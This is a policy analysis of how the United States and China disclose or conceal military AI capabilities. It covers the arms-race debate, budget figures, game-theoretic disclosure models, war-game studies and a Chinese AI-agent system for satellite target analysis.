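# Disclosure and secrecy in the military AI rivalry between the United States and China

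## What the two militaries use AI for, and what makes a rivalry an arms race

Military AI is any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from reading satellite images to steering weapons. The United States and China, the two largest military spenders, are both adopting it for intelligence analysis, targeting, war planning and uncrewed vehicles. Neither lets the other inspect what it has built. Apart from espionage, American officials learn about the AI of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, from papers that Chinese researchers publish, weapons that Beijing parades and records that outsiders find. Chinese officials learn about American AI in much the same way. When a capability becomes public, the rival may speed up its own work, hide more, reveal more or do nothing. People who debate which response to expect often start from the claim that the two countries are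 in an AI arms race. Whether they are depends a good deal on funding that the US Congress has not approved.

### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose a truck carrying anti-ship missiles parks under trees near a coast, and the opposing force wants to destroy it. Satellites and drones take far more pictures of that coast each day than analysts can look through. An image-recognition program trained on thousands of labeled photographs marks the few frames that contain something shaped like a launcher, and an analyst then looks only at those.

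A photograph may not show whether a truck is a launcher, a decoy or a timber lorry, so software compares the sighting with radio emissions from the same spot, radar tracks and older pictures of the same road. The best-known American program of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which combines such data on one screen. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would support Maven, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

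The next step is target nomination, in which the truck joins a list of possible targets to be ranked. Software that ranks them is a decision-support system, which analyzes information and proposes targets or plans that people may accept or reject. Human control is the principle that a person, not an AI system, makes a given military decision, though the United States and China have published no shared definition of it. Human control is weaker if the person approving targets sees only those the software put on the list.

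The strike needs a plan that specifies which aircraft or missile to use, from which base, by what route, and with how much fuel. An AI agent could help with this. An agent is a program that splits a goal into steps and uses tools to carry them out. It is usually built on a language model, a system that learns to produce text from large amounts of existing text. In *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, an October 2024 opinion piece from the Belfer Center, the military fellows Richard Farnell and Kira Coffey urged the Pentagon to start experimenting with agents in joint planning. They suggested that an agent could reorder the target list as conditions change, predict shortages of fuel and munitions, keep planners informed of the enemy's likely moves, and write the orders that follow from a commander's choice. They expected that having agents write orders would save hundreds of working hours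 in every planning cycle, but they reported no trial.

Hackers may first break into the network that connects the truck to its radar, and AI can help them search that network for flaws. An uncrewed aircraft may then carry out the strike. AI lets it stay on course when jamming cuts the radio link, recognize the truck in the last seconds of flight, and divide up targets with other drones. Defenders use automation too. Paul Scharre (2021) pointed out in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that militaries already leave the close defense of ships, bases and vehicles against incoming rockets and missiles partly to machines, because people react too slowly. Image software compares pictures from before and after the strike to judge whether the truck is gone.

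### Four routes to disclosure

A disclosure is any event that makes a military capability public, whether or not the capability's owner intended it. Disclosures happen in four ways, which differ in who chooses the timing and how much outsiders learn.

Official statements, such as budgets, strategy papers and speeches, contain only what a government chooses to disclose. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War (a name the Pentagon has used alongside "Department of Defense" since September 2025) asked for $2.4 billion for "AI-enabled deterrence". It said the money would "accelerate disruptive capabilities" and classified the other details, so China's leaders know the sum but can only guess at its purpose.

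A deliberate display meant to impress or deter, such as a parade or a televised test, is also called a capability demonstration. It shows hardware much better than software. Experts interviewed for Euronews' *‘AI is the key to global power status’* (2026) considered the extent of China's military AI unclear even after public displays of autonomous drones, AI-powered naval weapons and "robot dogs".

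Scientific papers and patents reveal far more about method. In 2026, for example, Chinese researchers published a description of the Air Target Agent System's design. But a published design may never reach a unit in the field. Leaks and outside research expose information the owner did not choose to release, as when analysts piece together a program from purchasing notices. This information tends to arrive in fragments, so analysts have to guess at what is missing.

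### The security dilemma

A state's disclosure can alarm a rival even when the state has no plan to attack anyone. Political scientists call the underlying problem the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. Robert Jervis gave the standard account in a 1978 article. Charles Glaser later objected that making a rival less secure isn't obviously bad, since it may deter aggression. He saw the problem as the rival's response, which can leave both sides where they started or worse off.

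Scharre applied this to speed. If one military automates a decision to gain a few seconds, its opponent has a reason to automate the same decision, and both may end up with less control over how a war escalates or stops. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, asked what the United States should do if competitors let machines make decisions faster than people could, "even if they're bad". One answer came from Farnell and Coffey, who wrote that failing to be the first great power to harness AI agents was a greater risk than adopting them early. A Chinese planner could reason the same way about the United States, and that is enough to create the dilemma.

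Governments have some tools for easing the rivalry. A confidence-building measure is an agreed or unilateral step, such as a notification or a hotline, that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting weapons. One example is an incident channel, an agreed line for warning the other side about a dangerous event involving AI. Reciprocal transparency goes further, with each side revealing comparable information on condition that the other does. Verification is how one side checks that the other's statements are true or its commitments are being kept.

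### The dispute over the label

Scholars generally use "arms race" to mean a build-up in which each side's effort is largely a response to the other's. AI researchers warned of one in a 2015 open letter, and in 2020 Will Roper, then the US Air Force's acquisition chief, spoke of a "digital arms race with China". Others rejected the phrase early, including Pascal and Hwang (2019), who argued in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race* that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than racing.

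Scharre's objection was more exact because it used a numerical definition of an arms race, which the political scientist Michael Wallace had proposed in 1979. Under that definition, the military spending of two or more states must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic causes. The states must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25. Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably met the conditions about capabilities and policies, but argued that they did not meet the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had found about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, roughly 0.7 percent of the total.

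For some years afterwards, the American figures were consistent with this. The market-research firm Deltek searches each Pentagon budget for AI-related programs by keyword. Its *Examining AI-Related Programs in the FY 2025 Defense RDT&E and Procurement Budget* reports a total of $20.9 billion, almost unchanged from 2024 and $2.4 billion below 2023.

In April 2026 the Trump administration requested $1.45 trillion for the Pentagon for fiscal year 2027, 44 percent more than Congress had enacted for 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). The Department of War assigned $102.5 billion of it to technology and autonomy, including $53.6 billion for drones and defenses against them, $46 billion for AI infrastructure such as government-owned computing centers, the $2.4 billion for secret "deterrence" work, and $500 million for a set of showcase AI projects.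 The items labeled as AI total $48.9 billion, or 3.4 percent of the request. That is about five times the share Scharre used, but the comparison is rough because the 2020 estimate covered research and most of the new money would go to infrastructure.

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group accounts for most of the drone money. It replaced an earlier drone initiative called Replicator, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Its budget would grow from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in a single year, which Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) described as apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. Some of that increase is an accounting effect, because the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists the $53.6 billion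 as a "multi-year investment", and comparing it with one year's spending overstates the pace of growth.

More importantly, these sums are only requests. All but $1 billion of the group's money, and all of the $102.5 billion, is in a $350 billion package outside the regular budget. The administration wants to pass that package by reconciliation, which lets a bill pass the Senate on a simple majority. After the November midterm elections, McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that such a bill was probably no longer an option. President Trump renewed his call for it on November 12, but observers thought the full request was unlikely to succeed, according to Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*. Six days later, Senate majority leader John Thune still called it an "open question" whether Republicans had the votes, according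 to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question" whether Senate GOP can pass*.

Even without the extra package, the autonomous warfare group could get an additional $3 billion from the regular spending bill, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary, *Defense, 2027*. That is a small fraction of the request but about thirteen times the group's 2026 budget. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* puts the whole bill at $1.07 trillion, about 6 percent more than the Pentagon's enacted total for 2026, before inflation and excluding military construction. The United States would therefore pass Wallace's growth test easily if the extra package became law, but would fail it with the regular bill alone.

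China's official figures do not meet the test. Beijing announced a 2026 defense budget of 1.91 trillion yuan ($276.7 billion), a nominal rise of 7 percent, according to *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?*, a data project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Janes, the defense publisher, counts eleven consecutive years of single-digit growth. Outside analysts think the true total is well above the official one. Every figure in the table except the first is an estimate.

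| Source of the figure | China's military spending | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government | about $246.5 billion | 2025 |
| Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | $335.5 billion | 2025 |
| International Institute for Strategic Studies | $341 billion | 2025 |
| US Department of Defense | 32 to 63 percent above the official budget | reported in 2025 |
| Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, adjusting for lower Chinese prices | about $471 billion | 2024 |

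A higher level of spending does not by itself mean faster growth. The inflation-adjusted series that CSIS uses rises from $86 billion in 2006 to $335 billion in 2025, or a little over 7 percent a year. That rate is above what Wallace called normal and below the arms-race threshold.

None of these figures isolates AI. China gives no breakdown when it announces its budget, as The Standard's *China boosts defence spending 7pc in drive to modernise by 2035* noted, and its occasional reports to the United Nations separate only personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. The official budget also omits some military research and development, which presumably includes a good part of the AI work. Readers therefore cannot tell from the published totals whether PLA spending on AI is growing at 5 percent a year or 50.

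Wallace's condition about motive is no easier to meet. The Senate Appropriations Committee justified its bill by pointing to Russia, Iran and North Korea as well as China, and to low munitions stocks that American operations in 2026 had exposed. The Department of War wants $36 billion of the extra package mainly for barracks and other facilities, and defended the AI infrastructure partly by arguing that scattered purchases of computing equipment waste money. Rivalry with China is one motive, but the budget doesn't show how much of the spending it explains. On the evidence of late 2026, "arms race" is too strong a term, because the United States has proposed an abnormal build-up that Congress has not funded, and China's AI spending is unknown. "Security dilemma" describes the situation without requiring figures that don't exist.

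Calling the rivalry an arms race has practical consequences. Scharre worried that militaries that believe they are racing will skip tests. Schedule pressure can lead to skipped tests even without a close rival. Under such pressure, the program for the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 service members.

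### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

A missile needs a factory, a launcher and a crew. Satellites can photograph much of this, and a treaty can limit how many missiles a country has. AI is mostly software, so an engineer can copy it in minutes or change what a drone does overnight without changing how the drone looks in satellite images.

How well military AI software works depends on the data it was trained on and the systems it connects to. An image-recognition program trained on pictures of desert may miss a truck in a forest, and a good targeting program is of little use if its output can't reach the unit that fires. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon, warned in 2017 that the reliability of the leading AI methods was still immature and that engineers might have no way to validate them. A military may therefore not know how capable its own system is until it has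 run under realistic conditions, and foreign analysts who rely on promotional material know less.

AI is also dual-use, meaning that it has both civilian and military uses. Scharre compared it to electricity and the combustion engine. The same computing center can train a targeting model one week and a translation model the next. Private companies pay for most AI development. Counting their spending as military would greatly overstate the total, but leaving it out would miss technology that the armed forces can buy later.

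Estimates of American military AI spending differ, even though the US budget is relatively open. For 2027, MeriTalk reported $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control combined, including $46 billion for a multi-year "AI arsenal". The Congressional Research Service listed the arsenal at $29.5 billion, perhaps partly because it counted only procurement and research money. Analysts could also measure fielded systems, manufacturing capacity or business adoption, but *AI and Arms Races*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, warns that experts agree so little on which statistics matter that a careful selection can support almost any story about who is ahead.

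## What theory predicts when one side reveals a capability

Military AI is hard to count from outside, so a government has some choice about what its rival learns. A government with a good targeting system may want its rival to know about it, because a weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists. But disclosure can also help the rival defend itself, copy the system or argue for a larger budget. Political scientists and economists have modeled this kind of choice, mostly for nuclear weapons, submarines or company earnings. Their predictions depend heavily on their assumptions, especially about whether the rival can check a claim.

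### Deterrence against surprise

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long 2020) describes a trade-off between political advantage in peacetime and effectiveness in war. In their account, a state reveals a secret capability when the deterrent gain exceeds the loss from countermeasures. That loss depends partly on the capability's uniqueness (whether the state could get the same advantage in another way) and partly on how quickly and how well the state expects its rival to respond. As a shorthand, a state reveals if G > r × V, where G is the political gain, V is the wartime advantage the state couldn't replace, and r is the share of that advantage the rival would probably cancel.

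During the Cold War, the United States concealed some capabilities and revealed others. In the 1960s it was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would build quieter ones. *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, an earlier essay by Green and Long (2017), reports that a spy ring gave the secret away and that the Americans needed years to recover part of what they lost. In 1983, after Soviet air defenses shot down Korean Airlines Flight 007, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to show that Moscow was lying, although this exposed its ability to listen in. But the United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet Air Defense Forces were a slow bureaucracy that would probably resist an expensive overhaul of its communications.

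A state can also reveal part of a capability. Reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, Holmes (2020) suggested showing what a weapon can do while withholding the technical data. The United States apparently managed this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s. The Soviets learned that stealth worked, while American counterintelligence fed them misleading details about how. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft.

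For military AI, whether revealing a capability helps probably depends on which part of the system is revealed. A rival that learns which images fool a recognition program can cheaply and quickly repaint its trucks, but it has no such easy fix if it learns only that the other side's staff can draft a strike plan in minutes. If Green and Long are right, governments should advertise the speed and scale of their AI and keep its training data and known failures secret. Holmes's warning about secrecy also applies to software. Crews that never practice with a hidden system under realistic conditions may find that it works badly when they need it.

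Most scholars before Green and Long thought that states had little reason to signal secret capabilities, partly because they were studying crises and wars, when surprise is most valuable. In *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu identified three exceptions that apply even in a crisis: a state may reveal a capability as a substitute for military action, to make brinkmanship less risky, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

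### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

Green and Long assumed that a state already has a secret weapon. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, the economists Baliga and Sjöström (2008) asked how secrecy affects the decision to build one. In their model, a big power with advanced weapons faces a small power that has none. The small power decides whether to pay for a weapons program, which may fail, and then whether to admit inspectors. The big power then decides whether to attack. Its leader may be a dove who doesn't want to attack, a hawk who attacks whatever the inspectors find, or an opportunist who attacks only if the small power is unarmed.

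If everyone can see who is armed, the small power always invests in weapons, because they deter opportunists and help it fight if an attack comes anyway. If nobody can see, the big power can't tell a successful weapons program from a failed one, so even a successful program deters no one. The small power then has less incentive to arm, because weapons only help it fight.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the small power's weapons program costs 3, has an even chance of success, and would produce weapons worth 10 to it if it were attacked. Investing is worthwhile only if the probability of attack is at least 60 percent, since 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3. If the small power never invested, the big power would work this out and attack more often. In equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing course alone, the small power invests just often enough to hold the probability of attack at 60 percent,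 and doubt about its arsenal deters some attacks even when it has no weapons.

The result needs several assumptions:

- The big power's leader may be an opportunist. Otherwise there is nobody for doubt to deter.
- There is a small chance that the small power's leader is "crazy", for instance willing to share weapons with terrorists. The big power would rather attack than leave advanced weapons with such a leader. A normal leader who has weapons therefore hesitates to show them, for fear of looking crazy. Without this assumption, everyone discloses.
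- The program is cheap enough that the small power would build weapons if it couldn't hide the outcome, but expensive enough that it won't always build them behind a veil of doubt.
- Secret weapons are useful in war, and the small power cares little about the prestige of public ones.

Baliga and Sjöström also assumed cheap inspectors who never make mistakes, so the benefit of ambiguity in their model doesn't come from poor inspections. Ambiguity still carries a risk, because an opportunist who can't see whether the small power is armed may attack it when it is. If the weapons program is expensive enough, the fall in arming outweighs this risk, and every kind of leader of the big power prefers ambiguity. If the program is cheap, some opportunists prefer inspections even though these lead the small power to arm.

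The United States and China fit the model poorly. Both already have advanced weapons, and neither is likely to attack because it learns that the other lacks targeting software. A narrower lesson still applies. A weaker side may get some protection from its rival's uncertainty about its capabilities, and if a transparency agreement removed that uncertainty, the weaker side might build the capabilities it had previously only let others suspect.

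### Why silence can look like weakness

Economists who study companies reached almost the opposite conclusion about secrecy. In 1981 Grossman and Milgrom each showed that nearly every sender may end up disclosing, a result economists call unraveling. According to *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (Shrestha, Subedi and Shrestha, 2026), only the sender with the least favorable information stays silent if disclosure costs nothing, others can verify it, and everyone knows that the sender has the information.

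In a hypothetical example, a state's AI capability is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. The state knows its number and wants its rival to think the number is high. It can publish proof of the true number or say nothing.

Suppose all states stay silent at first. The rival assumes each has the average capability, 50. Any state above 50 does better by publishing, so those states publish. The rival then knows that a silent state is between 0 and 50 and assumes 25. States between 25 and 50 publish next, which lowers the estimate for the silent ones to 12.5, and the process continues until it reaches 0. Almost every state reveals its capability, because the rival takes silence as a sign of weakness.

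Now let publishing cost the state 20, because the proof gives the rival clues for countermeasures. Call the lowest capability that a state still reveals t. Silent states then lie between 0 and t, and the rival puts them at their average, t/2. A state exactly at t must be indifferent between publishing, which is worth t − 20, and silence, which is worth t/2:

t − 20 = t/2, so t = 40.

A state at 50 publishes because it gets 50 − 20 = 30, more than the 20 it would get by staying silent. A state at 30 stays silent because publishing would get it only 10. Jovanovic and Verrecchia introduced fixed costs of this kind in the early 1980s, and Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, gave a general condition that covers them. If P is the rival's estimate of a silent state's capability, x the true capability and c the cost, then P = E(x | x < P + c). The estimate must equal the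 average capability of all the states that prefer silence at that estimate. If every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely, that average is (P + c)/2, so P equals c and the threshold for publishing, P + c, equals 2c.

Suppose next that the rival publishes a comparable system. Much of the method is now public, so the state's loss from publishing falls to 10. The threshold drops to 20. States between 20 and 40, which used to keep quiet, now reveal, partly because they lose less by publishing and partly because silence has become more damaging.

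| Cost of revealing | Lowest capability revealed | Share of states that reveal | Rival's estimate of a silent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | just above 0 | nearly all | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 percent | 10 |
| 20 | 40 | 60 percent | 20 |
| 50 or more | none | none | 50 |

One side's disclosure can prompt the other to disclose too, if it makes publishing less risky. But it could also increase the risk, because a rival that publishes excellent work shows that it has engineers who could exploit whatever it learns in return.

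Some states also stay silent if the rival can't be sure they know their own capability, as the economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985. This is a realistic possibility with untested AI. Suppose the disclosure cost is again zero, and there is a one-in-four chance that a state has no reliable test results. The rival can't tell an untested state from a weak one, so its estimate of silent states stays higher. The threshold settles at about 33, which means that a third of the states that know their capability stay silent. These weak states average about 17 and are as numerous as the untested ones, which average 50, so the silent group as a whole averages about 33.

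### Claims nobody can check, and capabilities anyone can copy

The example so far assumes that a state can prove its claims. If the rival can't check a claim, a state at 10 can announce 100 as easily as a state at 100 can. The rival therefore keeps its original estimate of 50 whether or not the state speaks, and unraveling never starts.

A demonstration is harder to fake than a statement, but outsiders can misjudge it. Holmes recalled the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships looked formidable because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck. American ships had better weapons but looked unimpressive because the weapons were in silos inside the hull.

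Talk that cannot be verified can still help when both sides would rather avoid a build-up. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström 2004) models two sides that each prefer not to arm if the other holds back, but arm if they expect the other to. A small chance that one side would arm regardless can make an arms race certain. But if that chance is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which the two sides talk first and the probability of an arms race falls close to zero. Such talk is about intentions, and it gives neither side a reason to believe the other's boasts about how well its software works.

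The example reverses for a state that wants to look weak, perhaps to avoid export controls or keep a rival from raising its budget. With proof available at a cost of 20, states now reveal if they are below 60, so silence implies strength. A state at 60 is indifferent between appearing as 60 at a cost of 20 and letting the rival assume the average of the silent group, which is 80. In practice, proof of weakness is hard to produce. A successful test can show that a system works, but not that a state has nothing better in a secret laboratory, so a state that wants to look weak will probably say little.

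A rival that doesn't know whether a government wants to look strong or weak can't infer either strength or weakness from its silence. The government may even have reasons to want both. In *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries*, a country faces one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were growing strong. Under some conditions, its best course is to keep both uncertain. The Pentagon has a milder version of this problem, since it gains from looking strong to Beijing but may get more money from Congress by describing China as ahead.

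How easily a rival can copy a published capability affects which states stay silent. Suppose that in the example, publishing lets the rival copy a fixed share of whatever the state has. If the share is 40 percent, a state at 80 loses 32 and a state at 20 loses 8. As long as the share is below one half, unraveling still continues until every state publishes, because the strongest silent state always gains more by publishing than it loses. Above one half, nobody publishes, because even the state at 100 would keep less than the 50 it could get by staying silent. Bertomeu and colleagues likewise found that a positive disclosure cost doesn't necessarily prevent full disclosure, particularly when the cost isn't constant.

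Whether a rival can copy a capability is a separate question from whether it is unique in Green and Long's sense. They thought a state more likely to signal a capability that can be duplicated, because losing it matters less. But if the rival can duplicate it, disclosure may also give the rival a weapon. Two other scholars emphasized the danger of technology spreading in a published exchange with Green and Long (Allison, Herzog and colleagues 2020, *Correspondence*). The danger is greater for AI than for submarines because software is so easy to copy.

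### Match, hide, reveal or ignore

When one side discloses a capability, its rival can match it by building something similar or a defense against it. The rival can also hide more of its own capabilities, reveal more of them, or ignore the disclosure. These responses can overlap, as when a government matches a capability in secret.

Whether a rival tries to match a revealed capability depends heavily on how far behind it thinks it is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing for a powerful and dangerous military technology. Each state divides its effort between speed and safety, and poor safety can cause a disaster that harms both. In the model, when capabilities become public, states compete less if they find they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they find they are close.

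The dominant effect depends on decisiveness, Emery-Xu and colleagues' term for the degree to which a small lead settles the race. In their formula, state 1 wins with probability e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)), where k is each state's performance and m is decisiveness. A lead of one unit gives a 73 percent chance of winning if m is 1, and more than 99 percent if m is 5. They found public information less risky than private information except when decisiveness is high. Ignorance of a rival's progress can drive a race, as it did in the Second World War. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail to build an atomic bomb, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." Military AI has no obvious finish line, so the model is a better guide to the search for a single breakthrough than to years of gradual adoption.

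A safety warning can lead a rival to speed up. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, modeled an AI company that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. A public warning helps others protect themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the company is ahead. The competitor speeds up if it thinks this is likely enough to justify the cost and the added risk of an accident. Companies that are ahead stay silent more often because they have the most to lose if the competitor speeds up, so a warning is weaker evidence of a lead. In the model, government rewards for warnings lead to more of them and, in a wide range of cases, make each one more likely to speed up the competitor. Adding a confidential channel reduces the chance that a public warning has this effect. If the competitor can't hope to catch up, evidence of a lead discourages it instead.

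A state that reveals a capability sometimes wants its rival to match it. An article in War on the Rocks argued that selective disclosure can lead adversaries to doubt their own weapons and waste money on the wrong ones, and it counted the unveiling of the B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft as successes against the Soviet Union. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* used the same two aircraft as case studies, along with the B-1 bomber and a missile-defense experiment. The Pentagon may welcome heavy Chinese spending to counter an American program that never works.

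A government is likely to hide its capabilities when it sees how much outsiders have learned from its papers or purchasing notices, because it then expects more harm from openness. In the worked example, raising that harm from 10 to 20 stops every state between 20 and 40 from disclosing. Bargaining gives another reason to hide. Emery-Xu and colleagues cited earlier models in which states that are considered weak build up arms secretly to get better terms, and in which states keep capabilities secret even when this makes war more likely.

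The unraveling argument for revealing in return depends on demanding conditions. The rival must want to look strong, have a capability to show and be able to prove it. Otherwise, anything it displays in response may be only a boast.

A government may ignore a disclosure because its spies had already reported the capability, it doesn't believe the claim, it has already committed its budget, or it is too far behind. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that isn't very capable doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

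These responses are hard to tell apart from outside. The table lists signs of each that observers could look for in a real case, along with other possible explanations for those signs.

| Response | Evidence for it | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Match | New money for a similar system or a defense, in documents that cite the disclosure | Plans that predate the disclosure |
| Hide | Fewer papers or purchasing notices, stricter publication rules | A general tightening of secrecy |
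| Reveal | A comparable display or publication soon afterwards | A parade or budget date fixed long before |
| Ignore | No visible change | A secret response |

### Experiments on revealed capabilities

No published war game or survey experiment seems to have tested how American or Chinese officials change their own AI programs after learning about the other side's. The closest is CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, a set of crisis simulations from early 2023 designed as a randomized controlled trial. The organizers varied what players with at least ten years of national security experience knew about how far a rival great power had built AI and machine learning into its national security institutions. This had no observable effect on the players' strategy.

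That result favors "ignore", but only for decisions in a crisis. Players in a simulated confrontation between nuclear powers have urgent concerns and do not set defense budgets. A defense ministry that reads the same information in peacetime has years to act on it.

In a larger game, described in *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 national security experts in 48 teams advised the US president during a crisis with China in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers randomly varied whether a team's own new AI weapon was described as highly accurate and whether its crews were well trained. Neither difference had a significant effect on the teams' recommendations. In the second round, the weapon misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia. Some teams then faced a China that sought to escalate, and others a China that sought to keep the status quo. This difference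 did change their choices. The researchers did not vary what players knew about Chinese AI, and the sample leaned toward American views.

Research on other technologies gives some reason to doubt that uncertainty about a weapon leads directly to a first strike. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a war game with 580 players and found that uncertainty and fear about cyber vulnerabilities created no immediate incentive for preemption.

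*Evidence of the unthinkable* examined nuclear weapons tailored to limited uses, with both a survey experiment and an online war game called SIGNAL. The presence of such weapons appeared to make escalation more likely in the survey, but the effect was weaker in the game, where players had to act against one another. Surveying officials about how they would respond to a rival's new AI system might overstate their reaction in the same way.

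## The Air Target Agent System, published by Chinese researchers in 2026

Surveys and war games only approximate how officials react to news of a rival's AI. An actual disclosure came in April 2026, when Wang Lei and colleagues at the Aerospace Information Research Institute in Beijing described the Air Target Agent System, software that uses AI agents to analyze satellite images. The institute is part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a state research organization outside the armed forces, but the paper appeared in the *Journal of Space Engineering University*, and the PLA Aerospace Force runs that university.

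The paper reached a wider foreign audience about a month later, on May 29, when the South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, published Kong's (2026) article *China touts AI ‘brain’ to speed up satellite targeting*. The Star, a Malaysian newspaper, reprinted it as *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance*. The test results discussed here come from Kong's article, which leaves out much of what an engineer would ask about.

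A patent application by Qi, Luo and colleagues (2026), *Large model-intelligent agent cooperative dynamic extensible remote sensing target interpretation system* (machine-translated title), gives a fuller account of how such software works. Wang's institute filed the application, number CN122024017A, on January 27, and it became public on May 12. Its title and claims don't mention the Air Target Agent System, so the connection is an inference. The inference rests mainly on the shared institute and on the design, which closely matches the one in the newspaper, including the way the software recovers from faults. One of the nine inventors is also named Wang Lei, but this is weaker evidence because the name is very common in China.

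### From a typed request to a finished analysis

In remote sensing, the study of the Earth from satellites and aircraft, a "target" is any object the software is meant to find, such as a destroyer or a bridge. According to Qi and colleagues, most existing systems look for targets with a fixed pipeline, a series of programs that specialists chain together in advance. Images go through the same steps in the same order, and adding a new algorithm or type of data means changing the underlying code. The inventors wanted a language model to put together a new series of steps for each request. Wang's team called its version an "AI brain plus tool army".

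If an analyst asks the system to analyze operations at a port, the language model splits the request into subtasks, which The Star lists as ship detection, vessel classification, dock analysis and traffic prediction. The software then determines, for every pair of subtasks, whether one depends directly on the other's result.

The planning software uses these answers to build a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with a box for each subtask and an arrow for each dependency. The arrows never form a loop, because none of the subtasks in a loop could start. A subtask that depends on another runs after it, and independent subtasks can run in parallel.

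Neither the article nor the patent claims specify which of the port tasks depend on others, but the dependencies are fairly easy to guess. The software can't classify a ship it hasn't found, and a traffic forecast presumably needs to know which ships are present and which docks are busy. Dock analysis may need only the image. The running times in this table are invented.

| Subtask | Needs the result of | Running time | Start | End |
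|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship detection | nothing | 64 seconds | 0 | 64 |
| Dock analysis | nothing | 144 seconds | 0 | 144 |
| Vessel classification | ship detection | 80 seconds | 64 | 144 |
| Traffic prediction | vessel classification and dock analysis | 54 seconds | 144 | 198 |

The four subtasks take 342 seconds when run one after another, and 198 seconds when dock analysis runs alongside the detection and classification of ships. The individual subtask times are invented, but the totals match those that Wang's team reported, so parallel running alone could explain the whole saving. A programmer who drew the same graph by hand would get the same speed-up without a language model. The language model removes the need to draw a new graph for each new kind of request.

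Each subtask also needs an image-processing algorithm. The software looks up which algorithms suit the type of task and which suit the type of image, since one that finds ships in ordinary photographs may be useless on radar images. It then scores the candidates with a utility function, a formula that turns an algorithm's qualities into a single number, and picks the best.

The patent claims don't specify the formula. For example, the score could be an algorithm's accuracy in percent, minus one point for every five seconds it takes. An algorithm that is 92 percent accurate and takes 60 seconds would score 80, and one that is 86 percent accurate and takes 20 seconds would score 82, so the software would choose the less accurate one. If the penalty were one point for every ten seconds, the scores would be 86 and 84, and the software would choose the more accurate one. Whoever sets the penalty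 decides how much accuracy to give up for speed, and may do so long before anyone asks about a particular port.

When a subtask fails, the execution software sends the error information back for analysis. The planning software looks up a remedy that fits the diagnosis, and the subtask runs again. Qi and colleagues listed three remedies: allowing more time, using fewer samples of the image, and switching to another algorithm. During the port test, a target-recognition model failed because other work was already using the graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The system switched to another model without human help.

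The phrase "without human intervention" tends to hide the limits of this kind of recovery. Using fewer samples or a second-choice algorithm may let a subtask finish, but with a worse answer. The feedback loop also starts only when a subtask fails, and a wrong answer doesn't necessarily count as a failure. If a recognition model mistakes a tanker for a naval supply ship, the subtask finishes normally and the error goes into the traffic forecast. An enemy would use decoys and camouflage, which cause undetected errors like this.

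### What the port test measured

The Star gives four results. For the graphics processors it reports only the size of the increase.

| Measure | Without the system | With the system | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the port analysis | 342 seconds | 198 seconds | 42 percent less |
| Task success rate | 70 percent | 90 percent | 20 points higher |
| Use of central processors | 34.2 percent | 67.8 percent | 33.6 points higher |
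| Use of graphics processors | no figure | no figure | 148.4 percent higher |

If the graphics processors' use is measured as a share of their capacity, it can't exceed 100 percent, so a rise of 148.4 percent means the older method used no more than about 40 percent of that capacity. One would expect a pipeline that does one thing at a time to leave chips idle.

Whether higher processor use is good depends on what the processors are doing. Multiplying time by use gives a rough measure of total work, provided that both figures are averages over the same runs on the same machine. The central processors did the equivalent of 117 seconds of work at full capacity with the older method (342 × 0.342) and 134 seconds with the new system (198 × 0.678), about 15 percent more. The graphics processors did about 44 percent more. The language model may account for some of this extra work.

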